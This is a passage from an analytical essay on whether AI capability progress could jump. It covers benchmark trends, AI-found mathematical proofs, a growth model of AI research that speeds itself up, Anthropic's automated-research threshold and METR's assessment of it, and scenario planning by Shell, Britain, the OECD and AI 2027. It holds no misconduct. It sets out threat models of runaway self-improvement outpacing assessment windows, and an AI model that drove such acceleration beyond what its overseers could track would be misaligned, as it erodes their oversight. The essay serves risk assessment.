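| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.

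Whether 41.3% is a jump depends on the scale and on the models used to draw the trend. The obvious scale is percentage points, and the alternative is log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use into a straight line. Each row below is based on a line through two earlier scores, extended to 9 November 2026.

| Earlier scores | Scale | Prediction for November | Lead of Fable 5.2 |
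|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% in October, 15.8% in June | Percentage points | 25% | 9 months |
| 2.5% in October, 15.8% in June | Log-odds | 43% | None |
| 2.5% in October, 8.3% in May | Log-odds | 20% | Just under 6 months |

The first row shows a clear jump and the second shows none, although both use the same data. Log-odds is better because it allows for the S-shape, but using it is still a choice. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so nobody can say in absolute terms how big a leap was.

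The third row leaves out Fable 5, which was more than three months ahead of the models before it. On that slower trend, Opus 5.5 and Astra look ordinary, while both Fable models stand out. This resembles dprkay's suggestion that Anthropic's largest models are a step above the rest.

On balance, the last step falls short of a jump under the six-month rule. Going from 21% to 41.3% equals 3.6 months of progress at the faster log-odds rate and 5.3 months at the slower one, before subtracting the time that passed between the models. The step is still very large for people who do this work for a living, from about 50 projects to about 99.

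The starting point is uncertain. If the first agent had completed 4 projects instead of 6, the lead in the third row would shrink to 3 months, and with 9 projects it would grow to 11. The Center for AI Safety also tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with stronger scaffolding (the software that lets a model use files and programs) than it had used before. Some of the rise up to June therefore came from the scaffolding, though Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 in the same round did not.

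A high score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee.

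### Did benchmarks give notice of the 2026 proofs?

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems within about three months. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are to solve. In November came an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

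Benchmark results had shown that AI was becoming very good at mathematics. Models went from solving under 2% of FrontierMath's problems in late 2024 to saturating its hardest tier, and Astra's mathematics score was a record. But nobody could have predicted from those scores which open problem AI would solve, or when. To predict when, a forecaster needs to know how difficult the problem is on the benchmark's scale. Benchmark authors can estimate the difficulty of their own problems because they know the answers, but nobody can measure how long an open problem takes to solve before it has been solved.

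The effort was also far greater than what benchmarks measure. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours make up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. If each agent had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 would succeed is about 10%. If a better model raised each agent's chance to one in 10,000, the figure would be 63%. An ordinary benchmark run, with one or a few attempts, would almost certainly record no successes for either model. Real agents share partial results, so the true numbers would differ, but a modest gain in ability can turn a probable failure into a probable success when the effort is that large. Automatic proof checking makes this possible by picking out the one correct argument among thousands.

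AI Impacts' method would not count these proofs as discontinuities in themselves, since the number of such problems solved by AI started from zero. They are closer to the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a sudden result of steadily improving abilities. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports this reading. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of a separate refutation on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released its own. Because two companies reached this result in the same month, a general rise in ability is a more likely explanation than one lucky breakthrough.

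This should only partly reassure risk assessors, because results that most mathematicians would have called decades away arrived while an index showed smooth progress and a benchmark was saturated. A dangerous ability could arrive in the same way if the task also needs only one success among thousands of attempts and the attacker can recognise that success. Assessors would get better warning if they repeatedly tested models on unsolved problems of graded difficulty and recorded the effort used, because they could see when the easier problems started being solved. Epoch AI now lists the benchmark *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, and the same design would work for software flaws that nobody has yet found.

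## Whether automated AI research could make progress jump

AI systems already do part of the research needed to improve AI. If each new system speeds up the search for the next, progress could accelerate. Shah and colleagues would count progress of this kind as continuous even if capability leapt suddenly when measured in calendar time.

### Why DeepMind counts it as continuous

DeepMind argues that automated research would make one of the inputs to AI progress grow faster, which doesn't break the assumption of approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues give the same answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that the returns on better AI designs could compound until the effect was practically a jump. They agree that progress could be very fast in calendar time, but expect it to stay roughly continuous relative to the inputs.

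This position is consistent, but it becomes hard to test if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The research input is then the stock of chips multiplied by how much the AI can do with them, so it rises in proportion to the AI's capability. A plot of capability against research input would be a straight line however fast both rise. A test would need a separate measure of effort, such as the number of experiments run.

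Even if the assumption is true, it is little reassurance to someone who plans by the calendar. METR's staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If progress had become ten times faster, their interviews would still have taken eleven weeks, and in that time the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in about two years.

### A model of research that speeds itself up

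Shah and colleagues use a standard model of economic growth to ask whether the loop would keep accelerating or run down:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. The left side is the growth rate of A. I is the research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and if it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises it by only 41%. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

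Now suppose that AI does all the research and that computing power stays fixed at an amount c. Research effort is then c × A, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. Putting that into the formula gives

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This is faster than exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. Economists write the condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the result a "software-only singularity" because it needs no new chips. If r is below 1, new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve, and each doubling takes longer.

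Shah and colleagues take their estimates of r from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues. The best data came from computer chess, where r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That gives a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 1.12, which suggests that the loop would slow down but doesn't rule out acceleration. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant amount. Nobody knows how well any of these fields represents research on leading AI models, where the loop would run.

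The model also leaves out experiments. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a large number of AI scientists may have to wait for the same chips. Shah and colleagues accept that this omission makes the model overestimate growth. But the model also holds computing power fixed, while companies keep buying more, which makes it underestimate growth.

Both corrections matter a great deal. The table sets λ to 1 and compares research that needs only researchers with research that depends equally on researchers and computing power for experiments. The last column shows the long-run doubling time if computing power grows fourfold a year.

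| r | What research needs | Doubling time of A, computing power fixed | Doubling time of A, computing power growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Researchers only | Each 15% longer than the last | About 5 weeks |
| 0.83 | Researchers and experiments | Each 63% longer than the last | About 4 months |
| 1.2 | Researchers only | Each 11% shorter than the last | Keeps shrinking |
| 1.2 | Researchers and experiments | Each 26% longer than the last | About 2 months |

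When experiments matter this much, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires r > 2, so even an r of 1.2 isn't enough. The condition would be less strict if better software also reduced the compute each experiment needs. But the last column shows that r < 1 is not necessarily safe. With more chips arriving every year, the chess estimate still allows software efficiency to double every few weeks or months. The dispute over whether r exceeds 1 is about whether growth eventually runs away, but progress can become too fast for a six-month assessment window long before that.

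All of this assumes that AI does the whole job. While people still do part of it, their share limits the gain. If AI does half of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher can get at most twice as much done. At 90% the limit is ten times, and at 99% it is a hundred. A steady rise in the automated share can therefore produce a sudden rise in research output as the share nears 100%, unless experiments limit progress first. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good similarly expected little warning, because he thought no machine would be really useful until it was close to the critical size.

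Other forecasts are less abrupt. Davidson's 2023 model gave a median of three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human mental work to AI that can do nearly all of it, while effective compute grew 10,000-fold. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, that growth would take a little over four years, so Davidson's median path is on average only about 1.4 times as fast as normal. In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI at 20%, which is too high for an assessor to ignore if the survey is roughly right.

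### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for this loop, which can be reached in two ways. The first is that its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second, which doesn't require full automation, is that the rate of progress doubles, from ninefold to 81-fold a year in Anthropic's example, and the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation.

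A doubling in the rate of progress counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it, but the trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best rate Anthropic sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, computing power keeps growing threefold a year, so algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, which means making three years of their usual gains in one. Cotra starts from a similar calculation. If researchers and experiments matter equally, making algorithms progress two to three times faster requires speeding up researchers' work by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Ideas also run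 out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed by late 2026 was around tenfold.

When Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, it relied on its overall pace and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Expectations are worth counting because measuring a rate of progress takes several models, so a company that waited to observe a doubling would find out months after it began. A company that acts on a forecast can start building the stronger precautions while there is still time.

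But it changes what a reader can learn from a dated risk report. Anthropic's August report described the models of mid-July, and in the public version the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

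In Anthropic's own example, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one, and nobody can measure AI progress that finely. Whether the July models counted as past the threshold therefore depended more on what the company expected to happen next than on the models themselves, and outsiders can't test an expectation by running a model. Anthropic could make the forecast easier to judge by publishing the expected rate, with a range and a date, alongside each report. Readers could then work out how quickly the description was going out of date. If the rate of progress has doubled, a seven-month-old description is behind by 14 months of progress at the old pace.

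### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best outside evidence on whether the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research has started. METR had data on benchmarks, training and staffing, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team accepted the estimate that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, though the estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

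The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

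The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration. Its policy guards against this by comparing progress with the fastest sustained rate, so progress at 1.9 times METR's baseline could be a smaller multiple of the policy's. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the threshold had already been crossed. That is plausible, but the published numbers alone don't establish it.

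A lasting change in the pace of progress is more likely than a one-off step at Mythos once unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz points out that including them makes the step much harder to defend, which also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. METR dated the internal models by when most employees could use them, so a model that the public never saw still counts. The finding surprised some researchers who follow AI timelines closely. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

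METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October, though it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Taken literally, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so progress without AI's help would have been around 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

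Epoch AI links the near-doubling of the pace of progress in 2024 to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from the results of their attempts. AI was doing much less research then, so a new training method can produce a doubling without any feedback loop. Such a speed-up may fade once developers have exhausted the gains from the method.

The interviews suggest that AI was helping staff try more experiments. One researcher said people used to skip some because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds it striking that this is close to the tenfold estimate. The match only weakly supports that estimate, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on an assumed balance between researchers and experiments, and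 the staff voted with emoji reactions. METR called the polls very loose evidence.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although staff reported "signs of life". *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reached a similar result with public models. It tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covered only one technique, and the agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, far less than a laboratory could spend. Still, the result is consistent with people having most of the good ideas and AI carrying them out quickly.

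So the growth model's main condition, full automation, did not hold in October 2026. METR measured an earlier stage, and the evidence doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether experiments will slow the feedback loop.

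### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself a few weeks earlier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

Then on 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview in which DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed much of the recent progress to recursive self-improvement. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, describes this as AI helping researchers to design models, adjust settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu called it a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and how quickly they came out, but did not claim that the process ran without people.

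The two statements conflict less than they appear to. AI can help greatly with many steps while the whole process, from idea to finished model, takes nearly as long as before, because people speed up the easy steps and then wait for the slow ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but these were variants that balanced speed against depth differently, not successive generations. The pace may also have picked up after the October report, in which case its conclusion was out of date within two months.

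DeepMind and Anthropic could both be right about their own acceleration. One company may use AI more heavily in research, or may have had more easy gains left to find. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers would fit a field in which some companies have sped up and others haven't, though METR did not offer that explanation. Both companies judge their own acceleration by methods that outsiders can't fully inspect, which is awkward for an assessor because each finding affects how much caution the company should take.

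### What Kaplan adds about algorithms

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

This claim concerns the sources of progress and doesn't show that progress has sped up. If it is right, though, the loop is easier to start, because AI researchers work mainly on algorithms, and automating their work has a larger effect when algorithms account for more of the progress. Suppose that a normal year's ninefold gain combines a sixfold gain from algorithms with a 1.5-fold gain from computing power. To reach 81-fold in a year, algorithms then have to advance only about 2.2 times as fast as usual,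 instead of three times.

Automated AI research weakens any reassessment schedule based on raw computing power. A developer could make a large advance without a larger training run, so a reassessment due at ten times the previous run's compute would not be triggered. A schedule based on effective compute, which also counts algorithmic improvements, would still register the gain, provided that the developer can measure its algorithmic progress as it happens.

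### Measurements that would decide it

Comparing DeepMind and Anthropic requires a common measure. Most simply, both could score their internal models on one shared index and date each model by when staff began using it. Kaplan's article provides another measure by publishing Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, in response to a similar release by OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. But it misses everything a model learns during reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent progress.

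A faster trend still wouldn't show that AI was the cause. A company could test this by randomly assigning some research projects the newest internal model and others an older one, then comparing how much each group improved its models. This would slow down half the projects, but only during the trial, and it would provide far better evidence than a poll.

| Measurement | If automation is driving progress | If it is not |
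|---|---|---|
| One index for all companies' internal models | Fastest rise where AI does most of the research | No link between the two |
| Pretraining loss over time | Falls faster without faster growth in computing power | Falls at the old rate |
| Projects with newer or older AI help, assigned at random | Clearly larger gains with the newer model | Similar gains |
| Repeated tests like Owen and Bye's | Results climb well above 15% | Results stay low |

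The second and fourth rows could mislead if read alone. Loss might keep falling at the old rate while reinforcement learning sped up, and AI could greatly accelerate human researchers' work without having any original ideas.

Companies would also have to estimate r for their own research to find out whether the loop will compound. They would need to record how much work people and AI systems did, how much computing power went into experiments, and how much algorithms improved as a result. If a tenfold rise in research work doubles progress for a while but then brings less each year, ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is improving. If the gains keep growing, an assessor should shorten the time window at once.

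Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that would provide part of the evidence on whether automated research could make progress jump: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its first set of figures and plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. The figure on computing power would be especially useful because it could show whether experiments are becoming the bottleneck. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment.

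## Whether scenario planning keeps unlikely futures in view

It may take years to collect evidence on whether the gains from automated research compound. Governments can use scenarios to prepare in the meantime, but scenarios help with an unlikely event only if planners keep that event among those they consider. Planners in other fields have struggled to do this for decades.

### What Shell wanted from scenarios

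Pierre Wack, who led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, explained its purpose in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. He argued that forecasts are usually roughly right because the world usually changes slowly. Managers learn to trust them, and then the forecasts fail when conditions shift, just when a warning would be most useful. Smooth progress in AI could mislead assessors in the same way, since each uneventful report makes it seem safer to assume that progress will stay smooth.

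Wack's team tried to separate what was truly uncertain from what was already bound to happen, such as flooding downstream in the days after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. In the early 1970s, before the oil shock of October 1973, the team saw that demand for oil was rising fast and that exporting countries would soon have little reason to pump as much as buyers wanted. It told managers that the comfortable forecast of plentiful oil would require three miracles at once.

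AI assessors could apply the miracle test to the assumption that progress will stay smooth until the next report. Suppose that assumption holds only if four conditions are met: nobody finds a much better way to use an existing model, no new training method produces models far more capable than the old trend predicts, automated research doesn't begin to compound, and no company has already made a large advance in secret. If each condition independently has a 95% chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is about 81%.

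Even good scenarios may not change what people do. According to Wack, Shell's managers found the early scenarios interesting, but no more than a third of the company's important decision centres acted on them. Wack was describing his own team's work, so he is not a neutral judge of its success.

### Why rare events drop out

*The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (Goodwin and Wright, 2010) compares scenario planning with expert judgement, statistical forecasting and prediction markets, and finds fundamental weaknesses in all of them when the event is rare. There are few past cases to learn from, and people who frame a problem the same way share the same blind spots. A workshop of such people can therefore write very different scenarios that all leave out the same possibility.

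Scenario authors also try to keep their stories plausible, which removes rare events one at a time. Suppose a team considers 30 separate disasters, each with an independent 1% chance of happening by 2030. It could reasonably reject every one as implausible, yet the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

Scenario authors also want coherent stories, and coherence is a poor guide to probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher figures, although a break accompanied by an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one.

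This matters for AI because some jumps are easier to tell a story about than others. Acceleration through automated research has a clear cause and a sequence of steps, and both the OECD and the British government included it. Nobody can describe the steps leading to a jump from a technique that nobody has thought of, so a team that removes "implausible or incoherent" combinations, as the British one did, will struggle to keep it.

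Goodwin and Wright suggest that an organisation can protect itself against bad surprises whatever their cause, or make its members challenge their own thinking, for example by appointing a devil's advocate. A scenario team could assign one member to defend rejected futures, and publish a list of those futures with its reasons for rejecting them. Protection is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the particular surprise, but it costs money even if nothing happens.

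### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of the risk after they exclude highly unlikely versions. They then judge how likely that scenario is within a fixed period and how much damage it would do.

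This gives departments something definite to prepare for, but it deliberately excludes the most extreme outcomes. In the 2017 register, officials anticipated a catastrophic flu pandemic, with a worst case of hundreds of thousands of deaths, but put the worst case for a new infectious disease at about 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

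In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee said the assessment neglected unlikely but very harmful events, paid too little attention to how one disaster can set off another, and was too secretive. It also objected to the two-year window, which makes a rare event look even less worth preparing for.

In the 2023 register, the government lengthened the window to five years for accidents and natural hazards, kept it at two years for malicious acts, and published much more detail. In 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 still found that planners had relied too heavily on a single pandemic scenario, and recommended that they assess a wider range of scenarios.

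This system covers AI only partly. The 2023 register classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that continuously erodes society, and in July 2025 the government included it in a separate analysis of chronic risks. The register scores acute risks, which happen as distinct events. These include cyberattacks, so the register had a worst case for some harms that AI could worsen, but it had no separate one for a sudden jump in AI capability. Such a jump would be an acute event, unlike the slow effects that the chronic label suits, such as growing dependence on AI.

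### How climate scientists report what they can't rule out

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, once had a problem much like that of AI risk assessments that assume smooth progress. Its 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not model them well. The IPCC said so, but a hurried reader could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the maximum.

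In 2021 the IPCC reported extreme sea-level rise separately from its likely range. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. It added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. It stated low confidence in this higher figure, but also said that low-likelihood outcomes belong in a risk assessment.

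The IPCC's 2021 format can be used even if nobody can put a probability on a jump, because it describes the size and cause of an unlikely outcome without giving a precise probability. An AI developer could likewise rate the risk under smooth progress, then describe the largest jump it can't rule out before the next report and say whether its safeguards would still work. The developer's statement would be weaker than the IPCC's, since physics limits how fast ice can melt and nobody knows of a comparable limit on AI. But readers would see that the risk rating applies only if progress is smooth.

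### The OECD's paths after fifteen months

The OECD's four paths for AI run to 2030, but their early parts can already be compared with events. Hobbs and colleagues started their software curves from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. They give GPT-5's task time horizon as 217 minutes in their text and 137 minutes in their table. METR published a figure of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so 217 looks like a misreading.

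By coincidence, the larger number is close to a later estimate. METR measured the same GPT-5 model again in January 2026 on a bigger set of tasks and got 214 minutes, 55% more than before.

November 2026 is 15 months after GPT-5's release. On the steady path, with a doubling every seven months, that allows 15 / 7 = 2.14 doublings, or a 4.4-fold increase. On the fastest path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first one already takes 6.3 months, the number of doublings n satisfies

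63 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 15

This gives n = 2.58 and a sixfold increase. If the first doubling takes the full seven months, 63 becomes 70 and the increase is 4.9-fold. The ranges in the table come from these two readings of the rule.

| OECD path | November 2026, starting from 137 minutes | November 2026, starting from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| Progress Slows | 7–8 hours | 10–13 hours |
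| Progress Continues | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 11–14 hours | 17–21 hours |

Starting from 217 minutes, the steady path gives 16 hours and the fastest path gives 18 to 22 hours. According to METR, the best public models reached up to 27 hours that month, which is longer than any path gives from any starting point.

That doesn't prove progress has left the OECD's range, because METR had moved to new and harder tasks by November. The January change alone raised GPT-5's figure by 55%, while the sixfold version of the fastest path is only about 35% above the steady path after 15 months. Changing the tasks can therefore affect the result more than the acceleration the comparison is meant to detect.

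METR's earlier results avoid this problem because they used the January task set. Six months after GPT-5, the OECD's fastest path, which starts at 214 minutes, reaches about 7 hours, while METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. After eight months, the path reaches about 9 hours, and the longest measurement was 17 hours. Both measurements are four to five months ahead of the path, but they are very imprecise because the January task set was nearly saturated. AI was most likely ahead of the OECD's fastest path in early 2026, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

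The stall path fits actual progress less well. It allowed for only one more doubling after GPT-5, and AI had probably completed that doubling by February 2026, when the OECD published the paper. Progress could still stop before 2030, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

The choice of baseline mattered more than the assumed acceleration. METR's January analysis gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that steady rate, a path starting from 214 minutes reaches about 40 hours by November 2026, roughly double the OECD's fastest path. Hobbs and colleagues finished their work too early to use this figure, but all four of their software paths are based on the same seven-month doubling trend, so varying the acceleration could not account for an error in the trend itself.

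A forecast with probabilities makes this kind of miss easier to judge. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 ran from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 hours at the 80th, which left a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The November figure of 27 hours falls well within that range. The OECD's readers can see that 27 hours is above the top path, but without probabilities they can't tell how unlikely the OECD considered such a result.

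### A slow future that 2026 had partly overtaken

Britain's Government Office for Science published its scenarios on 15 June 2026. At the lowest capability score, they describe AI in 2030 that supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Twelve weeks later OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and other famous results followed that autumn.

The word "autonomously" is open to some argument, since people chose the problem and set up the agents. But even the lowest score is meant to describe AI well beyond that of mid-2026. Within three months, only a careful reading of that word kept AI from meeting the description, so it was set too low, at least for mathematics.

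In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", the two full scenarios with slow progress, the examples of fields where AI beats experts are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. "Transformation Economy", where AI far outperforms experts from 2029, adds mathematics. In "Slow Burn", AI writes nearly all code by 2030, which Narayanan had already observed at many companies in September 2026.

In other respects the slow futures still look realistic. The AI in them struggles with open-ended tasks and with judgement, the same weaknesses METR found in current models in November. Newsroom America reported that Kapoor was not surprised by that result.

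The trouble comes from rating all AI capabilities on one five-point scale. AI in 2026 resembles a middle scenario in mathematics and a slow one in judgement, and a single score cannot show both. The OECD's nine separate indicators can show this difference, and its "AI as a Narrow Tool" variant, with strong coding and mathematics, fits AI's uneven abilities in 2026 better than any British scenario does.

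There were also signs in the OECD's data that mathematics might advance early. Hobbs and colleagues list competition mathematics at 119 minutes, with a doubling time of 2.9 months. Starting from mid-2025, it would reach their one-month limit in about August 2027 under the steady rule, or about November 2026 under the 10% acceleration. Competition problems are very different from open ones, so these figures would not have predicted the proofs, but they would have given officials a reason to watch mathematics more closely than the software curve suggested.

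### AI 2027 and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach to the official bodies. They wrote one detailed story of rapid progress at a fictional company called OpenBrain, aiming for predictive accuracy. They began with the period to mid-2025, continued one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. They later added a second, more hopeful ending in which developers slow down.

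A single-path story such as *AI 2027* keeps an unlikely future in view because readers cannot average it with milder ones. An official who reads four scenarios may plan for the middle two, but *AI 2027* has no middle scenario to choose. It also makes claims that others can check. Its weakness is that readers can mistake a single path for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for the arrival of human-level general AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

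Both statements can be true, because the most likely single year can come before the median. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 11% before 2027, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. If no later year is above 15%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the total passes 50% only in 2030. A government that planned only for 2027 would most likely be early, while one that planned for 2030 would have a 49% chance of being late.

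The group has since revised its forecasts. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 10 November all of the forecasters expected it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The British "Take-Off" scenario puts a similar level of ability in 2029.

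METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the best-known fast scenario, *AI 2027*, inferred from the report that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have, which put actual progress five months ahead of their scenario. This surprised them, because even in their most aggressive model run in August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

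The forecasters had published a probability, so they could see that their model had failed and start looking for the fault. If a rival model had given what happened a 20% chance, the evidence would favour the rival by at least five to one. Scenarios without probabilities can't be tested this way, so the people who write them learn less from being wrong.

The revision may still be an overreaction. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one (the bottom of METR's range) and AI caused 80% of the gain, the speed-up from AI would be 1.24 times rather than 1.7. Most of the group's simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several draw on Anthropic's figures or on METR's study of the company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these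 very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

On another measure, *AI 2027* is far ahead of events. Naam calculated that the task lengths it implies, at 80% reliability, are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. A 111-fold gap is about 6.8 doublings, or two years of progress at METR's recent rate. Even allowing for the messier work behind the internal figures, the scenario is either five months late or two years early depending on the measure, so a risk assessor would need to know which measure tracks danger.

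### Whether scenarios have changed decisions

Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in the foreword to the 2026 scenarios that officials across government had used the earlier set to stress test policies, but she named no policy that changed as a result. JD Vance, the US vice president, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that it influenced a decision.

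Pandemic planning shows that an official scenario can lead a government to spend money on preparation. Before Covid-19, the British government spent more than £400 million on antiviral drugs, mainly for a flu pandemic, because departments had a defined scenario and a duty to prepare for it. The drugs did nothing against a coronavirus, which shows the drawback of preparing for one worst case in detail.

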